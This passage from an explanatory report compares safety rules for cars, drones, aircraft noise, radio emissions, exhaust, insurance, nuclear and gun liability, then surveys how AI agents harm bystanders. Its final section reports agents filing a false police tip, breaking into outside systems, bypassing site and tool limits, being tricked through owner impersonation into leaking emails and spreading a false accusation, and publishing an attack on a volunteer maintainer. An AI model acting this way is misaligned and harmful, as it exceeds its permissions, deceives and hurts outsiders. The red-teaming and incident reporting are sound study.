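The rating programme is further along. NHTSA decided in November 2024 to add pedestrian tests to its ratings. Makers test their own cars at points on a 10 cm grid and submit the results. They may simulate some of the impacts if physical tests support the simulation. The agency then buys selected models and repeats ten of the head impacts and all the leg tests. If its head results differ from the maker's, it can correct all of the maker's head scores. Its leg results replace the maker's.

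Head tests count for 18 of the 36 points, and upper-leg and lower-leg tests for 9 each. A car needs 21.6 points to pass, so one with perfect leg scores needs only 3.6 head points, which is odd for a programme meant to reduce deaths. The agency also doesn't run the lower-leg test on vehicles whose bumpers sit more than 500 mm above the ground.

The programme was due to start with 2026 models, but the makers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for a delay. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the association said that makers couldn't prepare for a test whose official procedures the agency hadn't published, that they had less than a year to change their designs, and that they might have to pay for the same tests twice. It also argued that buyers learn little from a pass-or-fail result, and that such a result gives makers no reason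 to improve a car that already passes or is far from passing.

NHTSA accepted most of the points about timing and postponed the tests to 2027 models. It agreed that comparative scores would be useful but refused to wait for them, because pass marks had worked before. When it added forward-collision warnings in 2011, about 6% of vehicles met its criteria, and 92% did in 2023. For one kind of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models.

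These figures are weaker evidence for pedestrian ratings than they look. Warnings and brakes that prevent a driver from hitting the car in front also protect the driver, so buyers have a selfish reason to look for the tick, but they have no such reason to look for a softer bonnet. Makers had also pledged in 2016 to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their vehicles, which would have raised the braking figure even without a rating.

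The first results came out on 18 September 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models from 10 makers had passed. Makers choose which models to submit and have little reason to submit one that did poorly in their own laboratories, so the figure doesn't show what share of all models would pass. Buyers can at least see when a maker has submitted nothing.

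### The fight over automatic brakes

Congress ordered a braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year, including those of people inside vehicles. It gave most makers until September 2029 to comply.

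Carmakers petitioned against the rule, but in November 2024 the agency left it largely unchanged. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without improving safety much. In January 2025 the Alliance sued, calling the 62 mph requirement unrealistic (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). The government soon asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule.

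On 24 November 2026 the agency moved towards the makers' position by proposing to delay the main deadline to September 2031. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is slightly premature, because the proposal is open for comment for 60 days and the 2029 date remains the law until the agency makes the change final. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would make 1 September 2029 the latest date the agency could set.

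NHTSA justifies the delay with its tests of 2025 models, which found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also wants evidence on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash behind it. The safety campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group finds the decision "particularly confounding" because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

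Test failures are a good reason to doubt that carmakers can meet the standard today, but they are also to be expected several years before a deadline, and a standard that every car already met would save few lives.

Automakers have meanwhile kept their voluntary pledge to install automatic brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds now have them. But the pledge concerned braking for other vehicles. The disputed standard would add braking for a person who steps into the road at night, which is harder.

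NHTSA is partly responsible for the slow pace. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all of them late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The agency needs qualified people to write and update technical tests, and when a standard is delayed by several years, people go without its protection during that time.

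### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

Two European studies with almost the same title, *Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results*, compared cars' test scores with the injuries of pedestrians they hit. Strandroth and colleagues (2011) used Swedish crash and hospital records. On roads with limits of up to 50 km/h, people hit by cars with middling scores had a 17% lower risk of any permanent impairment than people hit by low-scoring cars, and a 38% lower risk of more serious permanent impairment. The researchers found no significant difference on faster roads, and they had too few crashes involving high-scoring cars to assess those cars.

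Pastor (2013) did the same with German police records. A pedestrian hit by a car that scored 22 points was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car that scored 5 (0.37% versus 0.58%), and the risk of serious injury was 16% lower. However, Pastor found no significant benefit from the first phase of Europe's compulsory tests. The early legal minimum may have been too easy to meet, or its effect may have been too small to detect.

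Neither study was an experiment, and cars with better scores may also be newer or have different drivers. Still, both studies suggest that the score reflects real differences in harm to pedestrians, at least at town speeds. For most tests of AI products, nobody has yet compared the results with harm to bystanders.

A safety test can use a valid proxy for harm and still cover only a minority of deaths. The American bonnet proposal covers crashes at up to 25 mph, which account for about 70% of pedestrian injuries, according to the trade publication CBT News. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) found that 2% of pedestrians died when the vehicle had been travelling below 30 mph, compared with 25% above that speed. Those figures imply that roughly five in six deaths in the sample happened in the faster crashes. Some of these drivers will have braked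 before impact, so the test may cover a few more deaths than that suggests, but the large share of deaths at higher speeds helps to explain why NHTSA expects a test aimed at the deadliest injury to save only 67 lives.

Light makes a similar difference. In Tyndall's data, 2.8% of pedestrians hit in daylight died, compared with 15.6% of those hit at other times. A braking test run only in good light therefore leaves out the conditions in which most of these deaths occurred.

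### The height of the front

The head tests measure how hard a vehicle's bonnet is, but they don't penalise the maker for placing it at chest height. According to a *New York Times* analysis reported in Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026), a typical saloon's bonnet is less than 30 inches off the ground, so a pedestrian's body rolls onto it. A current pickup's bonnet averages about 45 inches, which is above most people's centre of gravity, so it tends to knock the victim forward and down onto the road, sometimes under the wheels. A softer bonnet does little to protect a pedestrian who is knocked down this way.

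Tyndall measured how much the height of a vehicle's front matters, using a national sample of police reports from 2016 to 2021 on crashes involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. American records don't include a vehicle's dimensions, so Tyndall took these from a Canadian government database of the same models. That database doesn't list the height of the front, so Tyndall estimated it by subtracting the height of the side window, and 6 cm for the strip above it, from the height of the vehicle.

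The final sample had 3,375 crashes, 308 of which killed the pedestrian. In a logistic regression that adjusted for the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, light, weather, alcohol, and the age and sex of those involved, each extra 10 cm of front height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. The increase was 19% for men, 31% for women and 81% for children, though the figure for children is based on only 411 crashes. When Tyndall put height, weight and body type into the same model, only height remained statistically significant. The shape of the front appears to matter more than weight for pedestrians, although weight drove much of the "arms race" between cars.

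Tyndall then calculated the effect of limiting front-end height to 1.25 m. The limit would affect big pickups such as the Ford F-150, whose recent models average 1.41 m, but not the Honda CR-V. Passenger vehicles killed about 5,846 pedestrians in 2021, and in the sample 36% of the vehicles that killed someone were above the limit, by 12 cm on average. Lowering their fronts to 1.25 m would have prevented 509 deaths a year, or 7% of all pedestrian deaths. A limit of 1.1 m would have prevented 1,350.

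The estimate has several weaknesses:

- Most of the crashes dropped out. Tyndall began with 13,783, but many records lacked the vehicle's model or speed. The death rate was 9.1% in the final sample and 6.7% in the full one, probably because police fill in their reports more carefully after a death. A check on about 7,100 crashes without speed data gave a similar effect of height.
- Taller vehicles hit people at slightly lower speeds. If their drivers would go faster in lower vehicles, the limit would save 293 lives instead of 509.
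- The limit would affect mainly pickups, SUVs and vans, and the evidence is weakest for exactly these. Among them alone, an extra 10 cm went with a 19% higher risk, which was not statistically significant. Among ordinary cars the increase was 40%.
- Strictly speaking, the 22% is an increase in the odds of death. Odds and risk are nearly the same when death is rare, but in fast crashes it isn't, so the number of lives saved is probably somewhat too high.

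The estimate may also be too low, because Tyndall studied only what happens once a vehicle has hit someone. It therefore doesn't attribute to vehicle height the crashes that occur because the driver of a tall vehicle couldn't see the pedestrian. The *Times* analysis used a different method and comparison, and attributed 200 to 400 deaths a year to the growth of pickups and SUVs. I would not put much weight on any single figure in this range, but all of them are several times the 67 lives that the bonnet standard was expected to save.

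A maker could raise the front of a truck by 10 cm and soften the bonnet to match, and the truck could keep the same head-test score while becoming more likely to kill the people it hit. The head test is still worth having because it makes many slower crashes less harmful, but a pass doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe for pedestrians. A test for AI agents could have the same flaw if it capped each agent's requests to a website but not their combined load.

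A height limit would close part of the gap, but it is a crude rule. Tyndall doubts that a universal ban on tall fronts is likely and suggests that a more nuanced rule for all vehicles might work better, because lower fronts would make ordinary cars safer too. Low fronts are practical, since about a third of the light-truck models in the data already had fronts under 1.25 m.

Rules that protect a vehicle's occupants can also increase the danger to people outside. Carscoops traces some of the growth in blind spots to a 2009 standard that required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight. Many makers complied by thickening the pillars beside the windscreen, which protects occupants in a rollover but blocks more of the driver's view. The area hidden from the driver nearly doubled in the Chevrolet Silverado and grew by about 25% in the F-150.

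Carmakers reply that automatic brakes, cameras and pedestrian detection can prevent such crashes. Safety advocates answer that electronics sometimes fail and that drivers still need to see a child in front of the bonnet. The carmakers' trade association is also challenging the standard that would require those brakes to work in the dark, which weakens their case.

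## How do other product rules protect people who never chose the product?

Governments regulate car fronts, like many other things, mainly to protect people who didn't buy them. Rules on drones, aircraft noise, radio interference and exhaust gases all limit what a product may do to outsiders, and the maker usually has to show that it meets the limit before anyone uses it. Motor insurance and nuclear law focus more on ensuring that someone pays the victims. American gun law, by contrast, blocks most victims' claims against the maker.

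### Drones over people

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts small drones by how badly they could hurt someone underneath. The online edition of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings*, gives four categories:

- Category 1 drones weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams), including anything attached to them.
- Category 2 drones can be heavier, but must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy on impact.
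- Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds. These drones can't fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over other people at a closed site if everyone there knows about the drone, and elsewhere they can generally pass over people but not linger above them.
- Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate, as larger aircraft do.

Eleven foot-pounds, or about 15 joules, is the energy of an 11-pound weight dropped from one foot. The limit applies to the injury, not the energy the drone carries, so a drone that crumples on impact can be heavier or faster than a solid one. The Category 1 weight limit of 0.55 pounds is cruder, but anyone can check it with a kitchen scale. A rigid object of that weight reaches 11 foot-pounds after falling 20 feet, and drones fly much higher than that, though real drones bend and air resistance slows them.

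Impact energy doesn't measure the risk of cuts, so drones in the first three categories also can't have exposed blades that would lacerate skin. FAA (2021) compared this requirement to American car regulators' attention to window glass that cuts faces. Such cuts are relatively minor but can disfigure people.

For Categories 2 and 3, the FAA first accepts a test, analysis or inspection as a way to show compliance. The maker then self-certifies that its drone model meets the limit, and the FAA must accept that declaration before anyone flies the model over people. The maker must also tell the public about later defects and let the FAA inspect its facilities, and the FAA can withdraw its acceptance.

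A drone that stays over an open-air crowd must broadcast its identity and position under remote identification rules. This helps an injured person find the pilot, but the rules don't require the pilot to carry insurance.

### Noise under the flight path

People who live near an airport can't choose quieter aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has set aircraft noise limits since the 1970s, according to ICAO's *Reduction of Noise at Source*. National authorities certify that each new type meets these limits.

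During certification, microphones on the ground record the aircraft at three standard points. One is 450 metres to the side of the runway, another is under the departure path 6.5 km from the start of the take-off roll, and the third is under the approach path 2 km before the runway threshold. The result at each point is an effective perceived noise level (EPNL), measured in units called EPNdB. The Volpe Center (2017), an American transport research institute, defines it as a single number for a passing aircraft that accounts for the subjective effects of noise on people. In simplified form:

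EPNL = 10 log₁₀ [(1/10) × ∫ 10^(*L*(*t*)/10) d*t*]

Here *L*(*t*) is the perceived noise level at time *t* (in seconds), with a penalty for whines and other distinct tones. An aircraft with a steady level of 90 for 10 seconds scores 90. If the same noise lasts 20 seconds, it scores about 93, so the score depends on how long people hear the aircraft as well as how loud it is.

The current noise standard, Chapter 14, applies to new aircraft types submitted for certification since the end of 2017, or since the end of 2020 if they weigh under 55 tonnes. It is 7 EPNdB stricter than the previous standard, summed over the three measurement points (ICAO, 2016), so a manufacturer can make most of the reduction at take-off and much less at landing. ICAO's environmental committee has since recommended a stricter standard for new types from 2029, subject to approval by ICAO's Council. The committee considered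 noise and carbon dioxide together because the two are linked (ICAO, 2025). A design change that helps people near the runway can increase emissions that harm people elsewhere.

The limits also rise with an aircraft's weight, and they apply to one flight at a time, while residents may hear hundreds of flights a day. At London's three largest airports, the government limits total noise at night through a quota. Each aircraft has a quota count that doubles with every 3 EPNdB of certified noise, and the government caps the total count for each season. Certification thus provides the measurements that make the cap possible. Makers and airlines pay for quieter aircraft, and residents live with the remaining noise, though an airport may help with soundproofing.

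### Electronics that disturb other equipment

Computers and many other electronic devices give off stray radio waves. US rules, in eCFR's *Radiated emission limits*, cap the strength of these waves at a set distance. For home devices, the limit at 3 metres is 100 microvolts per metre in the main table's lowest band (30–88 MHz) and 500 in its highest (above 960 MHz). For business equipment, the limit in the lowest band is 90 microvolts per metre at 10 metres. Because the field weakens roughly in proportion to distance, this is equivalent to about 300 at 3 metres, or three times the home limit.

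The maker of an ordinary computer tests it and declares that it complies with Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits. Under eCFR's *General*, the maker must also ensure that users can't exceed the limits by adjusting easily reached controls. If a type of business equipment repeatedly causes trouble, the FCC can apply the stricter limits for home equipment to it.

The same rules state that the limits "will not prevent harmful interference under all circumstances". If the FCC tells someone that their device is causing harmful interference, they must stop using it until they fix the problem, even if the device passed its test and they were careful. A drone pilot or an airline has no equivalent duty to stop just because one person on the ground is suffering.

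These rules protect only some bystanders. Interference is "harmful" only if it endangers safety services, such as radio navigation, or seriously disrupts an authorised radio service. The rules don't protect cordless phones and other unlicensed devices from interference, so someone whose cordless phone crackles because of a neighbour's computer has no claim under them. People whose reception is protected can get the interference stopped, but they receive no compensation.

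### The car that recognised its test

Exhaust limits protect everyone who breathes near a road. *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (2023), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, links 35,400 premature deaths in Europe in 2015 to emissions from diesel vehicles. Nobody can trace one of these deaths to a particular car, so liability would deter very little. Governments instead rely on type approval, which requires a vehicle model to meet the limits before it can be sold.

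The newest European limits, Euro 7, became a condition of approval for new types of cars on 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) allows petrol cars 60 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and diesel cars 80, the same as before. It also limits brake dust to 7 milligrams per kilometre for cars with combustion engines and 3 for battery-electric cars. The title of Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) also mentions tyres, but the tyre rules don't start until July 2028, and the regulation as adopted left their limits blank.

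In the United States, carmakers certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet emission limits, and the agency issues a certificate for them, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Under the rules described in EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, companies can't sell a car without a valid certificate or install a device that defeats its emission controls.

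Volkswagen installed software that switched its cars' emission controls fully on during official tests and turned them down on the road. The tests took place in a laboratory, where the car drove on rollers in a fixed pattern, and the software recognised them from signals such as steering wheel position. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. The Congressional Research Service put the worldwide total at 11 million vehicles.

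Drivers had little reason to complain, since extra NOx doesn't make a car drive worse. The evidence came from outside the approval system. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with ICCT, whose 2014 analysis raised questions about what the cars emitted in use. The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion for civil claims.

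An earlier settlement had set aside up to about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners. People who breathed the exhaust received no individual payments, although Volkswagen also had to put billions of dollars into electric vehicles and a fund to reduce pollution. The owners had a real complaint, since Volkswagen had sold them illegal cars, but they were also much easier to find than the people whose lungs the cars had damaged.

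Fraud explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) states that road emissions substantially exceeded laboratory results, especially for NOx from diesels. European officials had been working on a better test since 2007, eight years before the scandal. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads with a portable analyser attached to the car.

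The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) describes how the road limit tightened. Because portable equipment is less precise, a car could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel. The multiplier fell to 1.43 and then, in September 2023, to 1.1, or 88 milligrams. Among the 117 cars the centre tested on the road, most of the diesels approved under the old procedure emitted far more than the laboratory limits of 80 or 180 milligrams, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new procedure met their road limits.

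The improvement is large, though the centre belongs to the European Commission, which designed the test. The result also holds only for the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the test allows, so a car could still pollute more outside that range. A manufacturer could also still try to make its cars detect when they are being tested on the road.

Euro 7 bans "manipulation devices", which include any design feature that makes a car seem to comply under test when it doesn't in ordinary driving. The definition depends on the feature's effect, so makers can't escape it by finding a new way to recognise a test. Cars must also monitor their own emissions, detect when NOx or particle emissions reach 2.5 times the limit, and be able to send the data anonymously over the air. Recognised independent laboratories can test cars already on the road. These measures would be useful for other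 products that could behave differently under test, including AI models.

### Paying for the driver nobody can find

A pedestrian injured by a car needs money even if the car met every safety standard. European Union law, chiefly Directive 2009/103/EC as amended in 2021, requires vehicle owners to carry insurance for harm to others. For injuries, each country chooses a minimum cover of either €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim. The minimum for property damage is €1.3 million per accident. These amounts are far higher than the American minimum that White described.

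Victims can claim directly from the driver's insurer. The insurer generally can't refuse because the driver had no licence or neglected the car's maintenance, even if the policy excludes those cases. It has to pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from its customer. This solves much of the problem with contracts between a company and its user, because the user's breach no longer reduces what the victim receives.

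But insurance doesn't determine who is liable. A British pedestrian usually has to prove that the driver was careless, while French law compensates injured pedestrians in almost all cases. Two people with the same injury and insurance cover can therefore receive very different amounts.

Each EU country must have a body that compensates victims of drivers who are uninsured or who flee the scene, at least up to the compulsory minimum cover. Britain has a similar system, in which the Motor Insurers' Bureau has paid victims of uninsured drivers since 1946. Insurers fund the bureau, so insured motorists pay for this compensation through their premiums.

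To prevent abuse, the EU rules let countries refuse claims for property damage by an untraced vehicle, since anyone could dent their own car and blame a stranger. Countries can't refuse these claims if the same accident caused significant injuries. They can also refuse to compensate a passenger who got into a car knowing it was uninsured, but a pedestrian, who made no such choice, keeps the right to compensation.

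The guarantee funds compensate people without making untraced drivers more careful. Ordinary insurance can make drivers more careful because insurers can charge risky drivers more. To do that, they need to know who the customer is and how often similar customers cause accidents.

### One company to sue after a nuclear accident

A serious reactor accident could harm thousands of people and involve hundreds of suppliers. The Paris Convention, which covers most of western Europe, makes the reactor's operator strictly liable and generally protects everyone else from claims. Victims don't have to find out whether a pump failed because of bad steel, bad design or bad maintenance. This arrangement, called channelling, also lets insurers put their money into one large policy for the operator instead of many overlapping ones for its suppliers.

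In return, countries can limit how much the operator pays. Since 2022 the convention has required a limit of at least €700 million for a nuclear power station, and operators must have insurance or other funds to cover it. A supplementary treaty adds public money, for a total of €1.5 billion. People can claim for injury or death for up to 30 years after an accident, because cancers take time to appear. They still have to show that the accident caused the illness, which is hard regardless of who pays.

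The United States takes a different approach under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators of large power reactors to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more, every such operator can be charged up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. The operator's insurance and the shared fund also cover suppliers, but the law doesn't make them completely immune.

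Critics call such caps a subsidy, because the operator doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Defenders answer that no insurer would sell unlimited cover and that private companies might not build reactors without a cap. Even without a cap, an operator may be unable to pay, like Shavell's judgment-proof utility. Japanese law put no limit on the operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, and the operator could pay it only with government support.

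### Why Congress protects gun makers

A person who shoots a stranger often has little money and may be in prison. Under Hay and Spier's residual liability, the gun's maker would pay whatever the shooter couldn't. Congress chose almost the opposite in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over criminal or unlawful misuse. Congress said that lawful businesses shouldn't be liable when criminals misuse products that "function as designed and intended".

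Under exceptions to the Act, victims can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. Relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington, the rifle's maker, under a Connecticut law on unfair marketing, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico, holding that it hadn't plausibly alleged that gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers.

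Another exception covers defective guns, but it doesn't apply if someone fired the gun deliberately in a criminal act. A victim therefore can't use this exception to argue that the maker should have fitted the gun with a lock that would have stopped a thief from firing it.

Supporters of the Act say that the criminal is responsible and that gun makers can't supervise their buyers. If makers had to pay for murders, they would raise prices for everyone, and harmless buyers might stop buying, as in Hay and Spier's example. Supporters also object to judges using damages to impose gun controls that elected legislatures have refused to pass. Many American cities had sued the industry before 2005, and the cost of defending such cases could ruin a company even if it won.

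Opponents of immunity reply that the threat of damages would give gun makers a reason to do more than raise prices. Makers could stop supplying dealers whose guns turn up unusually often at crime scenes, or add locks that only the owner can open. Opponents also point out that the shooter usually can't pay, so immunity for everyone else leaves many victims without compensation.

The case for immunity is strongest when a maker could not have prevented the crime, but the Act also blocks many claims about precautions that makers could have taken. Federal safety regulation doesn't fill the gap, because Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from setting standards for guns. European law also gives nuclear suppliers broad immunity, but victims can still claim against an insured operator. Congress created no comparable insurance or fund for people who are shot.

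### Which of these rules could AI products borrow?

| Regime | Who is protected | What officials measure | Who certifies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones (US) | People below | Weight, or injury severity expressed as impact energy | Nobody for the lightest; maker declares and FAA accepts for the middle categories; FAA certifies Category 4 | Pilot or maker, if found liable |
| Aircraft noise | Residents near airports | Noise at three points on the ground | National authority | Makers and airlines pay to reduce noise; residents bear the rest |
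| Radio interference (US) | Users of authorised radio services | Field strength at 3 or 10 metres | Maker, for ordinary computers | Owner of the device pays to fix it |
| Exhaust (EU) | Everyone who breathes nearby | Pollutants per kilometre, in the laboratory and on the road | National authority | Maker pays to comply; the public bears the remaining harm |
| Motor insurance (EU) | Road users and owners of damaged property | The victim's loss | No product certificate; the state requires a policy | Insurer or guarantee fund |
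| Nuclear liability | People and property near a reactor, possibly far away | The victim's loss | Nuclear regulator licenses the operator | Operator and its insurer, up to any cap, then sometimes the state |
| Guns (US) | Makers and sellers, from most suits over misuse | Nothing | No federal safety certificate for the design | Shooter, if able; otherwise usually the victim |

The drone, noise, radio and exhaust rules all rely on a physical quantity, a repeatable way to measure it and a company or person responsible for the result. Delivery robots meet all three conditions, so regulators could adapt the drone rules fairly easily by limiting a robot's weight, speed and force on impact.

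Rules for aircraft noise could partly carry over to AI agents that overload websites. Requests per second aren't a physical quantity in the way noise is, but a server can count them. The receiving server is a natural place to measure, just as aviation authorities put their microphones on the ground. A tested request rate for each agent could also support a limit on the combined load, as certified noise levels do for night flights in London. But an agent usually has no identifier like a number plate, and unlike a drone over a crowd, it doesn't have to broadcast who is running it.

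These rules fit a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions much less well, because no instrument can measure the danger to the people around that user in advance. But the company that runs the chatbot is easy to identify and, unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, can switch the product off after release.

Insurance and guarantee funds could cover harms that nobody can yet measure in advance, because they don't require a test of the product. They work only if someone is required to contribute. Motor insurers can collect from registered vehicle owners, and nuclear regulators know every reactor, but whoever sets up an AI fund would first have to decide whether developers, deployers or users should pay.

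The FCC's power to order a device off the air may be the easiest of these tools to apply to AI. The agency can use it after a complaint, even if the device has passed its test, and without proving carelessness. For an AI agent, a regulator would still have to find the person or company able to switch it off.

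## How do AI products harm people who do not use them?

No one can switch off a harmful AI agent until someone notices the harm. In July 2026 an agent run by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company took more than two months to find out.

### Agents that make mistakes

Anthropic had set an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site that asks the public for help with old murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message that the agent entered on the tip form late on 18 July, in which it claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

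Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A weekly check of the agent's logs would have helped much more than a strict deadline for reporting.

Prevention would also have been easy. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic could have prohibited that too, or given the agent copies of web pages to practise on. The police were unlikely to guess that an AI product was involved, because the message read like one from a hesitant member of the public.

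Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data without the required token or fee, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

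Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around an obstacle when it should stop, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

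More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the break-ins but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It has notified everyone affected, some of whom might otherwise never have learned what broke into their systems.

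The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left its test machines connected to the internet when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had asked for hacking and the usual safeguards were off. Disconnecting the machines would have been the simplest way to protect outsiders, and the institute no longer leaves them connected by default.

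### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent can also harm outsiders by following instructions from someone with no right to give them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer's files. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and an email account, and the researchers placed no restrictions on its tools.

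The paper reports eleven cases, one of which occurred after the two-week period. They show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. The paper uses "non-owner" for anyone without authority over an agent, which includes both the people who tricked the agents and the people harmed as a result. Only the people harmed are bystanders, and even they were mostly researchers who had agreed to take part.

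Several of the failures exposed other people's correspondence. A researcher who pretended to be in a hurry got one agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but passed on the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented those details for the test. In a real leak, the people who had written to the agent's owner would probably never have found out.

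One AI agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. The same agent later spread a false accusation after a researcher, using its owner's display name in a new private chat, told it that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to hurt the owner and all Jews. The agent emailed the warning to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented the post. The accusation damaged no real person's reputation, because the name is Hebrew for "wicked Haman", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.

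The agents sometimes resisted manipulation. One refused every attempt to make it spread a malicious message to other agents. But an attacker can keep trying, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

OpenClaw's makers could have prevented the false accusation most easily. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent on the chat service could identify its owner by a permanent account number instead of a display name that anyone can copy. The software could also ask for the owner's approval before sending a message to the entire address book. Owners could set up these checks themselves, but many won't think to do so until something goes wrong.

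### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent built with the same software harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who can show that they understand each change.

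The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for his personal information and presented made-up details as fact. He knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but not who was running it.

The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's follow-up post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator as claiming to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

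It is uncertain how much the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours in a row, and its long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is one of misuse, although the harm to Shambaugh was the same.

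The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down", but also one not to be an "asshole". A developer that screened for malicious instructions would probably have allowed the file. The operator could easily have prevented the harm by reading the post before it went online, but instead left the agent running for six days afterwards.

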